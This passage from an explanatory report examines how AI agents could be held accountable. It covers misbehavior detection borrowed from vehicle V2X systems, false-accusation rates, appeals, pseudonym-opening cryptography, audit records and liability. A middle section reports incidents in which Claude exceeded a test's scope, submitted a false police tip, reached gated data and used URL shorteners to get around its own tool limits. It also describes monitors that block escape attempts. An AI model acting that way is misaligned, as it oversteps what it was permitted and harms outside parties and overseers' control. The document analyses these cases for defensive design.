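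Even a yes-or-no answer can help someone track cars. With unlimited questions, the misbehavior authority could sort recorded certificates by car. For 1,000 certificates this takes at most 499,500 questions, one for each pair, which is not many for a computer. Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend that the other authorities demand proof that each request is authorized, limit how many they answer and how much they reveal, and keep logs for regular audits. The limit would stop someone from sorting a whole city's cars, but not an employee who wanted to know whether one car had been at two particular places, because that takes a single question. An auditor could catch the employee by checking whether the question was based on genuine reports.

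For agents, the equivalent question is whether the same agent wrote to both the Alder and the Birch, which the traveler's credentials are meant to hide from the hotels. An issuer could agree to answer that question only when both certificates appear in misbehavior reports. If the agents use anonymous credentials, nobody can answer it, and the hotels have to rely on limits and blocklists.

### Detectors tested on simulated attacks

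Brecht and colleagues left the detection algorithms to other researchers, many of whom use VeReMi, a public collection of simulated V2X messages labeled by kind of misbehavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) uses VeReMi to compare two detectors on five attacks. One learns from rewards and penalties as it works through a sequence of messages, and the other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. Sedar and Kalalas also deleted up to 20% of the data to imitate failed sensors, lost messages and blocked views. The table gives F1 scores, which would be 1.00 for a detector that caught every attack and raised no false alarms.

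| Attack | Reinforcement learning, complete data | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing at random | XGBoost, complete data | XGBoost, 20% missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| True position plus a fixed offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random positions | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speeds | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

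Of the five attacks, the fixed offset most resembles the car that reports its position as three meters to the left of where it is. The reinforcement-learning detector detected this attack well unless data was missing at random. When the gaps followed a pattern, as they might behind a large truck, it scored at least 0.80 on all five attacks.

Attackers can also exploit missing readings. In a further test with random speeds, the attacker filled them in with values chosen to look typical. Between 58% and 78% of these attempts got past the reinforcement-learning detector, though its overall accuracy stayed near 90%. At most 35% got past XGBoost. But when the attacker suppressed readings in otherwise complete data, XGBoost began flagging many honest messages as malicious, so an attacker might also be able to get innocent cars reported.

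*Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that used VeReMi, describes high rates of false alarms and missed attacks as a general weakness of existing detectors. An attacker can make these rates worse by corrupting the detectors' training data. In the study's design, each roadside unit assesses which other units to trust before they share what their detectors have learned. A detector that learned this way trained faster and performed better than one trained from scratch.

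Asavisanu and colleagues tested their system of probation and bans on simulated traffic in two cities. On average, it let through 230 times fewer bad messages than other approaches, but blocked about 4.2 times as many good ones.

Results like these show which detector copes better with known attacks, but not how often an authority would accuse an honest driver on a real road. Sedar and Kalalas publish accuracy and F1 scores but no separate false-alarm rate. For delayed messages, the better detector's accuracy of 0.91 and F1 score of 0.82 imply that at least about a fifth of the test data was misbehavior and that the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%. The share of misbehavior on real roads is presumably far smaller. Real sensors also fail in ways nobody has simulated, and real attackers adapt to detectors.

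Both detectors were also tuned to treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm. That makes sense for a car deciding whether to ignore a message, but an authority deciding whether to revoke someone should treat a false alarm as worse.

Public documents do not make clear whether any misbehavior authority now routinely revokes ordinary cars. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies, lists a misbehavior authority among the parts of a certificate provider's system. This shows that the industry plans to have such authorities, but not that any of them is revoking cars.

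### Why most accusations can be wrong

Even an excellent test will flag mostly honest agents if few agents misbehave. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 misbehaves, and a hotel's test flags 95% of those agents but also 1% of honest ones. Of 100,000 agents, 100 misbehave, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest agents. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged agents, or about 9%, actually misbehave.

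A second report helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Let p be the share of agents that misbehave, d the chance of catching one, and f the chance of a false alarm. If the authority acts only when k independent tests all accuse an agent, the share of its accusations that are right is

p dᵏ / (p dᵏ + (1 − p) fᵏ)

With two tests, the authority accuses about 90 misbehaving agents and only 10 honest ones, so about 90% of its accusations are correct. But it misses ten of the 100 offenders, while a single test would miss five.

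The result depends heavily on p, and nobody knows p for agents in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. If all agents misbehaved that often, a single accusation would be right about 96% of the time. But the model was asked to break into a simulated network, with its usual cyber safeguards off, so the test is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary tasks such as booking hotels.

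A much larger search found far fewer serious cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly to learn whether Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. An authority that revoked agents based on the first scan alone would almost always have been wrong.

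Two reports are also weaker evidence against an agent that deals with many hotels. If the traveler's agent writes to twenty hotels, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least two report it is about 1.7%. Among 100,000 such agents, about 1,700 honest ones would collect two or more reports. Even if every misbehaving agent also collected at least two, only about 6% of the agents with two or more reports would be guilty. Requiring four reports would raise that share to about 96%.

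The threshold should therefore rise with the number of hotels an agent has dealt with, but unlinkable credentials hide that number from the misbehavior authority. The issuer knows how many certificates the agent has collected, so it could give the authority a rough estimate.

### Reporters that share a mistake or a motive

The Alder and the Birch can easily make the same mistake if they buy fraud detection from the same booking-software company or use the same language model to judge conversations. If the model wrongly flags an unusual but honest request at one hotel, it will probably flag it at the other. The table shows what happens to two reports about each of 100,000 agents when the second hotel tends to repeat the first one's false alarms.

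| Chance that the second hotel repeats a false alarm | Honest agents accused | Misbehaving agents accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 90 | 15% |

If the two hotels always agreed, the second report would add nothing, and the figure would fall back to 9%. A misbehavior authority could reduce the problem by asking which detector each hotel uses and counting all reports from the same detector as one.

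Reporters may also lie. A hotel could falsely report a rival booking company's agents to push guests toward its own website. The hoarder could use its 20 credentials to file 20 complaints against the traveler, which would be a Sybil attack on the reporting system.

Asavisanu and colleagues make false complaints harder to make. Only a car in good standing can vote against another, and its vote must include a recent signed message from the target as evidence that the two were near each other. A car doesn't vote if its own sensors can't confirm or refute the other's data. Each car may vote against only one other car per period, and the period grows if others have just voted against the same target. An attacker therefore needs two cars for one attack and can't use either again until the period ends. These rules rely on a central authority that knows which pseudonyms belong to which car, so they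 offer less privacy than the SCMS.

Agents could follow similar rules. Hotels would report under their public names, so the authority could check that two reporting hotels have different owners. Agents that complain under pseudonyms could use the rate-limited tags that cap unpaid reservations. If the tag's input is the accused agent's certificate number, each credential holder can complain about that certificate only once.

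A report should also include the accused agent's signed messages, so that a hotel can't invent them. But a hotel could still leave out an earlier message that makes the others look less bad. If each signature also covered a hash of the conversation so far, the authority could notice gaps without reading the missing messages. The hotel could then send only the messages about the reservation, and the misbehavior authority wouldn't learn about the traveler's medicine.

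### What a hotel can't check

A car that reports false positions will eventually contradict physics, since two cars can't occupy the same space and a car can't move three meters sideways in a tenth of a second. An agent's claims about its principal can't be checked this way. "Two guests, three nights, arriving Friday" is equally plausible from the traveler's agent and from the hoarder. If the claim is false, the Alder finds out when nobody arrives, perhaps weeks later.

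A false position is also wrong by itself, whereas each of the hoarder's reservations looks innocent. Hoarding can be detected only by linking the reservations at all three hotels, which unlinkable credentials prevent. The hotels would have to rely on their shared limit on unpaid rooms to curb it.

Some of what an agent does can still be checked. A hotel can compare a booking with the signed limits in the traveler's delegation, see whether a payment arrived, or ask a bank whether it issued a document. Such evidence justifies revocation much better than a language model's classification of a conversation as suspicious.

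### What counts as misbehavior by an agent

Misbehavior by agents has no settled definition. A misbehavior authority would need one narrow enough for an outsider to apply to the evidence, because an authority that can punish vague offenses can exclude anyone it dislikes. The four kinds of conduct below would be a reasonable start.

| Misbehavior | Definition | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
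| Breach of stated authority | Doing something that the principal, the operator or the service has forbidden or not permitted | Booking at $200 a night under a limit of $150 | The signed limit and the signed booking |
| Fraud | Making a false statement of fact for someone else to rely on | Submitting a forged receipt for a deposit | The statement, and proof that it is false |
| Spam | Sending requests in bulk with no realistic prospect of a genuine transaction | Asking for 5,000 quotes to keep a hotel's agent busy | Counts of requests, which need some way to link them |
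| Manipulation | Getting another party to act by bypassing its judgment | Hiding an instruction to ignore the minimum price in a message | The message itself |

None of these definitions requires bad intent. An agent that overspends because of a bug has to be stopped as quickly as one whose operator planned the overspending. Intent matters more in deciding what happens afterward, since a repaired agent can return.

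Hard bargaining can include false statements that aren't fraud. Suppose the traveler's agent writes that $120 is its final offer, although she has authorized $150. This is false, but negotiators expect such bluffs, and the Alder can refuse. American professional rules for lawyers similarly forbid false statements of material fact, but ordinarily don't treat what a client claims to be willing to accept as one. If the agent instead falsely claims that the Birch has offered a room for $110, it commits fraud, because the Alder may rely on that factual claim and lower its price.

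Other tactics are unpleasant but shouldn't lead to revocation, such as the agent asking for a discount six times, threatening to book elsewhere, or mentioning the traveler's illness to gain sympathy. Inventing the illness would be fraud, but the authority could establish this only by prying into her medical history, so it would be better to leave such a case unpunished. Asking twenty hotels for prices isn't spam, because she may book any of them. Holding two rooms while she decides is fine if the hotels allow it.

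Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. Hidden instructions and text written to make the hotel's model malfunction are clear cases, but an ordinary persuasive argument is not, even if it works unusually well on a particular model. The authority could limit itself to messages that a human reader would recognize as instructions to the machine, but it would then miss subtler attacks.

### How long misbehavior can go unnoticed

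Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

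All four would count as breaches of stated authority. But using URL shorteners broke only a limit on Claude's own tool, and a website receiving the request would have had little reason to complain, so a system that depended on complaints from outsiders would have missed these cases.

In the best-known case, the website's owners didn't notice either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Fortune doesn't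 say when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it's unclear how much of the delay came before the discovery and how much came after.

The spam filter successfully did the job of a car's local check by discarding the tip. But it sent no report to anyone who could have stopped the agent from doing the same on the next site. Filters discard too much for anyone to investigate every item. A credential on the submission would at least have let the filter automatically notify the right operator.

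A delay of 81 days also makes it pointless to revoke short-lived certificates. If the traveler's agent uses certificates that last an hour, they will have expired, and the agent instance will probably have shut down, long before anyone investigates. The authority would have to act against the operator or the principal instead, which requires records that outlast the certificates. The longer an issuer keeps these records, the longer someone could misuse them to link innocent agents' actions.

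Searching transcripts afterwards can also miss misbehavior. Anthropic found three of the four cases of unauthorized access after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic identified that set only in August, while assembling material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

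An operator can act much faster on behavior it already knows to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models under test for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a human. After the website incidents, Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

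Operators can best detect misbehavior because they can see an agent's instructions and everything it does. But they have a reason to keep quiet about what they find, and the hoarder's operator may have ordered the hoarding. A misbehavior authority could give milder penalties to operators that promptly report their own agents. It would still depend on complaints from hotels to detect agents whose operators don't report them.

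### Appeals and wrongful revocation

Any workable standard of evidence will sometimes exclude an honest agent. Under the earlier assumptions, an authority that required two independent reports would revoke about 100 honest agents out of a million, along with about 900 offenders. If it required only one report, it would revoke nearly 10,000 honest agents. A small staff could hear 100 appeals properly, but probably not 10,000.

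In the SCMS design, a central manager sets guidelines to make sure that revocations are correct and fair, but even a wrongly revoked car has to enroll again. The misbehavior authority also can't notify the owner, because it never learns whose car it has revoked. The registration authority could notify the owner when the car next tries to collect certificates.

An agent's principal should get a notice with the reason and the evidence. The traveler could appeal without giving her name by signing the appeal with the private key of the certificate in question, which would show that the appeal came from the certificate's holder. She could also supply any messages that the hotel had left out. Someone other than the misbehavior authority should decide the appeal, and the burden of proof should stay with those who want her excluded.

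Even a fast appeal might come too late for a traveler who needs a room tonight. While the appeal is pending, the authority could suspend only her agent's unpaid reservations. The hoarder would appeal too, if only to gain time, but this restriction would leave it little to gain from the delay.

If she wins, the issuer resumes renewing her certificates and tells every hotel that received the accusation to discard it. The authority should record the mistake against the detector that caused it and give that detector's reports less weight. Penalizing hotels for every honest error would discourage them from reporting at all, so penalties should be reserved for hotels that fabricated or concealed evidence.

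Revoking an operator requires stronger evidence than revoking one agent, because all the operator's customers lose access at once. Reports about forty agents from one company may reflect a policy of hoarding, or a bad software update that the company could reverse within an hour. Unless the harm is severe, the authority should give the company that hour to fix the problem before revoking it.

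## Tracing a responsible party without tracking everyone

A misbehavior authority can cut off the agent that hoarded forty rooms without knowing who is behind it, but that doesn't pay for the rooms left empty. A party is accountable for an action if others can make it put the matter right, for example by paying or by stopping the agent. Identifying a party only means learning who it is. A deposit makes an unnamed guest accountable for an empty room. Learning that a shell company with no assets ran the hoarding agent would identify the culprit but recover no money.

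Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. She gives the examples of an agent that exceeds its budget, buys something its user had ruled out, or leaks confidential information during a legitimate task. The party who should pay may not be the one who can stop the agent or the one who gave the order. Suppose a company, X, runs agents for its customers:

| What happened | Who can stop the agent | Who gave the order | Who should pay |
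|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor hires X's agent to hoard rooms | X | The competitor | The competitor, and X too if it ignored complaints |
| A faulty update makes the traveler's agent reserve forty rooms | X | Nobody | X |
| An attacker hijacks the traveler's agent | X | The attacker | The attacker, or X if its security was poor |
| The traveler runs her own agent and types 40 instead of 4 | The traveler | The traveler | The traveler |

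While the agent is still taking rooms, the Alder needs to reach only the party that can stop it. Later it needs someone who will pay. Who gave the order matters mainly for punishment, or if X wants to recover its money from a customer. In the first three cases, the hotel could get what it needs without learning the traveler's name.

### Whom the law holds responsible

An agent can't own money or appear in court, so legal responsibility for what it does always falls on a person or an organization. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets two programs form a binding contract even if no human reviews it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California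 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

These rules require that a court can reach someone afterward, but they don't require an agent to name its principal to everyone it meets. American courts already have a procedure for this. A plaintiff sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the court to order an internet provider to identify him. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required the plaintiff to first try to notify the anonymous person and to produce evidence for the claim. The court then weighed the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Authorities could follow the same steps before tracing an agent.

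Payments face stricter rules. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) cites an American accounting law and the European Union's payments directive as rules that call for transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. The traveler's bank may therefore have to know who she is, but hotels that her agent only asks for information do not.

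### Three ways to open a pseudonym

Opening is the authorized step that links a pseudonymous action to a named responsible party. The vehicle system stops before this step. In the revocation process that Brecht and colleagues designed, the registration authority blacklists the car's enrollment certificate with the certificate authority's help. It doesn't reveal the certificate to the misbehavior authority, so the misbehavior authority excludes a car it can't identify.

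To find the owner, the registration authority would have to disclose the enrollment certificate, and the manufacturer would then have to identify the car that contained that radio unit. Tracing an agent would take fewer steps, because the registration authority would already know which operator or principal had enrolled.

The misbehavior authority signs its requests, so a proper investigation leaves evidence at both of the other authorities. But those two authorities each keep a hash of every certificate request, so two dishonest employees, one at each, could match their records and open every certificate without involving the misbehavior authority. If they worked from copies of the databases, the only trace would be a record of the copying, if anyone kept one.

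Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, include opening in the design. Any member of a group can sign a message, and anyone can check that some member signed it. Only an official with a secret opening key can tell which member it was. In a common design, each signature contains the member's identifier in encrypted form, with a zero-knowledge proof that the identifier belongs to a real member. With the curve points behind butterfly keys, the encryption works like this:

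1. The official picks a secret number z and publishes Z = zG.
2. To sign, a member with the identifier M picks a new random number r and includes C = rG and D = M + rZ.
3. To open the signature, the official computes D − zC, which equals M because zC and rZ are the same point.

For example, if z = 4, M = 5G and r = 3, the signature contains 3G and 17G. The official multiplies 3G by 4 to get 12G, then subtracts that from 17G to get 5G. If the member picks r = 6 next time, the signature contains 6G and 29G, which look unrelated to the earlier pair.

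The official can abuse this power without anyone else's help. Opening a signature requires only a copy of it, which any hotel's log would supply, and the calculation leaves no trace outside the official's own computer. Many later schemes require the official to prove that it named the right member, which prevents false accusations but doesn't reveal secret openings. Anyone who stole the official's key could also open every stored signature.

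A threshold design divides the opening key among several bodies. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To split z = 4 among three bodies so that any two can use it, take a line that has a height of 4 at zero, such as 4 + 3x. The bodies get its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Two of these points determine the line and therefore the 4, but lines through any single point can reach every height at zero. (Real systems use remainders and enormous numbers.)

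The bodies can open a signature without reassembling the key. For the signature with C = 3G, the first body computes 7C and the second computes 10C. Twice the first result minus the second is 4C, and subtracting 4C from D reveals the member. Neither body has learned z, so neither can open the next signature alone.

Any two of the three bodies could still conspire. If only one is dishonest, every opening involves an honest body that can record the request and refuse it if it looks improper. Suppose an attacker has a probability q of taking over each body in a given year, independently of the others. The probability of taking over at least two of three is

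3q²(1 − q) + q³

If q is 5%, this is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single official. With five bodies and a threshold of three, it is about 0.1%. The benefit shrinks if the bodies use the same cloud provider or answer to the same government. A high threshold also makes it easier to block a justified request, since two refusals stop an opening under a two-of-three rule.

| Design | Who could abuse it | What a proper opening leaves behind | What abuse may leave behind |
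|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle system, extended to name the enrolled party | The certificate authority and the registration authority together | Signed requests at both | Only a record of the copying, if there is one |
| Group signature with one opening key | The official who has the key | Whatever the official chooses to record | Nothing |
| Threshold opening, two of three | Any two bodies together | A request at two bodies | Nothing, if both are dishonest |

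In all three designs, someone must decide whom an opening names. If M identifies the operator, the Alder learns that company X ran the hoarder, and X can stop it at once. Only X knows which customer was responsible, and a court can decide separately whether X must name the customer. The traveler would have this protection too, unless she ran her own agent.

### Delegation records and the AUDIT session

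Opening a pseudonym reveals who a party is, but not what that party authorized. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. She knows the name of every company involved, but not which company's agent made the mistake.

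In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on standards that would answer such questions. The IETF declined in July, but in November it held a "birds of a feather" meeting in San Francisco for engineers to discuss whether to start a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of scope and charter.

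The architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose has four kinds of record. For the traveler's booking they might contain the following:

| Record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies and approvals | "Find a room near the clinic, with a refrigerator for my medicine" |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another | Her agent lets a subagent contact hotels until midnight |
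| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | She raises her limit from $120 to $150 a night |
| Action | What happened when a service carried out a request | The Birch books a room at $140 |

Each party records its own part, and a shared trace number connects the records. A signature proves who made a record. A receipt from a public log that nobody can rewrite proves that the record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. Neither proves that the record is true, but an auditor can compare the agent's record with the hotel's. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, if all the parties collude, or if the model is badly aligned.

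They want someone independent of the agent to store its records, since a company's own account of its agent won't convince a third party. Alternatively, each agent could store its own records and send copies to the agents it deals with. This requires more trust in the operators and would also give the hotels the traveler's records.

Records that can settle a dispute can also expose the traveler's purposes and limits. The instruction mentions her illness, and the change from $120 to $150 shows a hotel how much she conceded. If all three hotels receive the same trace number, they can match her inquiries even if her credentials are unlinkable. The draft's sample access token also includes a user identifier, "user-123", that the receiving service can read. After the November meetings, Flanagan warned that the information people exchange to establish trust in an agent could be used to identify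 its user.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several remedies. A public log can store only a hash of a conversation, although the entry still reveals that something happened at that time. The agent can use a different number with each service, or encrypt the trace number so that only an auditor can read it. An operator can also replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code before a message leaves the company, and keep the key. The operator can then identify those participants without asking anyone.

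For most bookings, the hotel needs very little of this. The traveler could keep the full records, encrypted, while the hotel kept the booking and a hash of her instructions. If she had hashed each instruction separately, she could show an arbitrator her $150 limit in a price dispute without revealing her request for a refrigerator. She could also lose the records or withhold those that hurt her case, so the arbitrator should be able to hold a missing record against her.

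### Is every power to trace a power to track?

Critics of opening argue roughly as follows:

1. To trace a pseudonymous action, someone must be able to get from the action to a name.
2. The same method works on any action, whether or not anyone did anything wrong.
3. Whoever applies it to many actions and sorts them by name has a record of what each person did.
4. Sooner or later, whoever controls the method will misuse it, lose it to a thief or have to use it for a government.
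5. Any system that can trace wrongdoers will therefore end up tracking innocent people.

The first premise is true by definition, although the name can be an operator's. The second is true of all three designs above, because an opening key works just as well on the hoarder's signature as on the traveler's, but it isn't true of every design. In 1988 Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor described electronic cash that reveals a spender's identity only if she spends the same coin twice.

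A similar rule could apply to unpaid reservations. Suppose a single-use reservation token hides the line 845 + 30x, where 845 identifies the holder. The hotel picks a number x, and the agent returns the line's value at x, with a proof that it used the right line. At the Alder, x = 2 gives 905, from which the hotel learns nothing about the holder. If the agent reuses the token at the Birch, where x = 5, it has to return 995. The value rose by 90 over three steps, or 30 a step, so the hotels can subtract two steps from 905 to get 845.

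No official has an opening key in this scheme, so none can abuse one. But the scheme works only for offenses that software can count, which excludes fraud and manipulation. It can also expose the traveler's name by accident, if two copies of her agent use the same token.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how much work each opening takes. At a millisecond each, one official could open a million stored signatures in about 17 minutes. If several bodies each had to review every request by hand and could manage ten a working day, they would open about 2,500 a year. That is too few to track a population but enough to follow a country's investigative journalists. The limit would disappear if the bodies were pressured into approving requests automatically.

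History supports the fourth premise. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used software for lawful wiretaps in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. An opening power will probably harm some innocent people, but the conclusion is still too broad because the power's design determines whether it can expose a few of them or everyone.

### No opening, or registered agents

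People who want no opening at all can weigh that probable harm against what society gets in return. A careful criminal will use a borrowed or stolen credential, so an opening will name the lender or the victim. If an attacker hijacks the traveler's agent, the trail leads to her. Records also outlast the rules in force when they were created. Her treatment may be legal in the city she visits and a crime where she lives, or become one later. If the system creates no link to her identity, neither a court order nor a burglary can extract one.

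People who want every agent registered can reply that the victims of an untraceable agent have nobody to sue. Deposits cover only small losses, and short-lived certificates may expire long before anyone notices the harm, so victims need a lasting record to find the culprit. Cars must already have license plates and companies must appear in public registers, and an agent can do harm in more places at once than a car can.

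PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports an August speech by Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community. Cossa said security officials had aimed to give each user and device as little access as possible, but agents now get everything they need to operate independently. He argued that this can succeed only if it starts with a common identity system, meaning one shared by government agencies, which the government doesn't yet have. An agency that tracks its own software exposes no private customers, so his argument is good support for registering agents inside an organization but much weaker support for a public register that would include the traveler's agent.

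**Compelled access.** In 2013 a US court ordered the email company Lavabit to hand over the private key that protected all of its roughly 400,000 users, because investigators wanted to monitor one of them. A register of agents and their principals would invite the same kind of order. If no one has the power to open identities, there is no such key to demand, but investigators can still demand the operator's logs, so the traveler is fully protected only if the operator keeps none. A threshold design offers some protection if its bodies are in different countries, but a government that all of them answer to can compel them together, as it could the two bodies in the Chinese system.

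License plates are a less reassuring precedent than supporters of registration suggest, because the records behind them can be misused. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private detective obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. Congress restricted access to such records five years later. Anyone who can search a register of agents can misuse it in the same way, whereas under a threshold design they would need accomplices. A ban on opening prevents such misuse by the authorities but not by the operator's employees, who can read the logs.

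Registration may give the Alder the name of a company in a country whose courts won't help. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft, notes that organizations whose agents meet generally have no prior agreement covering the interaction. If the operator is unreachable, the Alder can use the name to ban it but not to recover the price of a room. Opening bodies in several countries might also refuse a justified request, or a government might ask them to identify a dissident. They could follow a rule used in extradition and open a pseudonym only if the conduct is an offense in both their own country and the one making the request.

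A public register of operators does better on these tests than a register of agents or principals, because stealing or seizing a list of companies reveals nothing about their customers. Someone who runs her own agent is again the exception, since she would be on the list herself. A bank or a users' association could register in her place and answer for her, and it would then be the party that knows who she is.

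### Paying for damage without naming anyone

Many claims can be settled without revealing the responsible party if someone has already committed money to cover them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favors committing collateral before an agent acts. Its example is an automated financial market, where one malicious decision can empty a pool of funds too quickly for a later vote on the dispute to help.

A $150 deposit would cover one empty room at the Alder, but it wouldn't deter a hoarder who stands to gain more than that. A competing hotel might earn $400 by diverting a guest on a busy weekend. Deposits also tie up $300 for a traveler who holds rooms at two hotels while she decides, which is hardest on the people most likely to be comparing prices. And if the Alder decides when to keep a deposit, it can cheat an anonymous guest, who would have to identify herself to sue. A neutral party should hold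 the money and accept complaints signed with the key used to make the reservation.

Insurance can spread larger losses across many agents. The traveler's agent could prove in zero knowledge that it has at least $50,000 of coverage, and the Alder could claim against the policy without learning who held it. If one agent in 1,000 hoarded forty rooms at $150 each in a year, each of those agents would cause $6,000 in damage. The total for a million agents would be $6 million, so an annual premium of $6 per agent would cover it before expenses.

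The same calculation shows how insurance could fail. If a flaw in a popular model made one agent in twenty do this, the bill would be $300 million, and insurers generally avoid risks that hit all their customers at once. Liability policies also usually exclude damage that the policyholder causes on purpose, as a hoarder does. Insurers would want each customer's record before setting a price, so they could become another party that tracks agents.

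Motor insurance provides a precedent for the deliberate cases. British insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of drivers whom nobody can trace. Operators could pay into a similar fund for hotels. The Alder would get its money whether or not anyone found the hoarder, but the hoarder would lose nothing and could start again the next night. Hotels might also invent losses, so the fund would have to require signed reservations as evidence.

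If each operator is answerable for all its agents, responsibility falls on the party that can stop them. The Alder would bill company X, and X would decide whether to pursue its customer. If naming X would reveal too much because it has only forty customers, the certificate could hide the operator's name and let threshold bodies disclose it when a claim was large enough. An operator could still be a shell company that closes when the first bill arrives, so an issuer would have to require a bond or proof of insurance before enrolling it. That requirement would favor large companies over small ones and over people who run their own agents.

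The hotels and operators also have to agree on who pays when several companies' agents are involved. If X's agent hired a subagent from another company and the subagent made the forty reservations, each company could blame the other. X could pay the Alder first, then use the delegation records to recover the other company's share. The hotel would then stay out of the dispute and would not need to keep a record of the traveler's instructions.

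Making X liable for everything its agents do would also give it a strong reason to watch even its honest customers closely, keep detailed logs and turn away anyone who looks risky. The traveler could then stay anonymous to every hotel while the company running her agent studied her conversations more carefully than before. Lawmakers who make operators liable would therefore need to limit how long operators keep those logs and how they use them.

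## Why vehicle credentials have been slow to deploy, and what that implies for agents

Engineers planned the SCMS for 300 million American vehicles. By 2022, General Motors was the only carmaker that had gone beyond testing and sold Americans cars that exchange V2V messages, and it had stopped after about 25,000 Cadillacs. Agent credentials will probably face the same trouble if the certificates caused the slow deployment, but the precedent is less discouraging if the causes were specific to radios and cars.

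### From reserved spectrum to a withdrawn mandate

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio spectrum, reserved 75 megahertz (MHz) for vehicle messages. Vehicles were to send them using Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. Satellite companies already used the band and did not reach an agreement on it with the transportation industry until 2008, according to *Connected Vehicles* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

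The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced in 2014 that it was considering a mandate for vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages, and proposed one on January 12, 2017. The rule would have required all new cars and light trucks to send the messages. NHTSA estimated that warnings about crossing traffic and left turns, once fully in use, could prevent at least 439,000 crashes and save about 1,000 lives a year.

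The FCC, by contrast, had asked in 2013 whether Wi-Fi devices could share the band. In November 2020 it gave 45 of the 75 MHz to Wi-Fi and similar devices, and told vehicle users to switch to cellular V2X (C-V2X) in the remaining 30. C-V2X is a newer standard based on mobile-phone technology, and C-V2X and DSRC radios cannot read each other's messages. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) repeats the reasons: DSRC services had not materialized in 20 years, other technology could provide many of the same safety features, and the public would benefit from faster Wi-Fi.

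Transportation groups sued and lost in August 2022. NHTSA withdrew its proposal on November 20, 2023. The FCC adopted final technical rules for C-V2X exactly a year later, 25 years after it first reserved the band.

### The position in 2026

The United States still has no mandate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) sets nonbinding targets. Its targets are for two carmakers to be producing cars with the new radios by 2028, or to have committed to them by that model year, and for six carmakers to be selling them by 2036. In 2025, the industry group 5GAA celebrated the first American "Day One Deployment District", in Atlanta.

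Recent public counts of American cars with V2X are hard to find. An older forecast in Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* was that Ford would start installing it in late 2024, but that only 16% of the vehicles built in North America in 2030 would have it.

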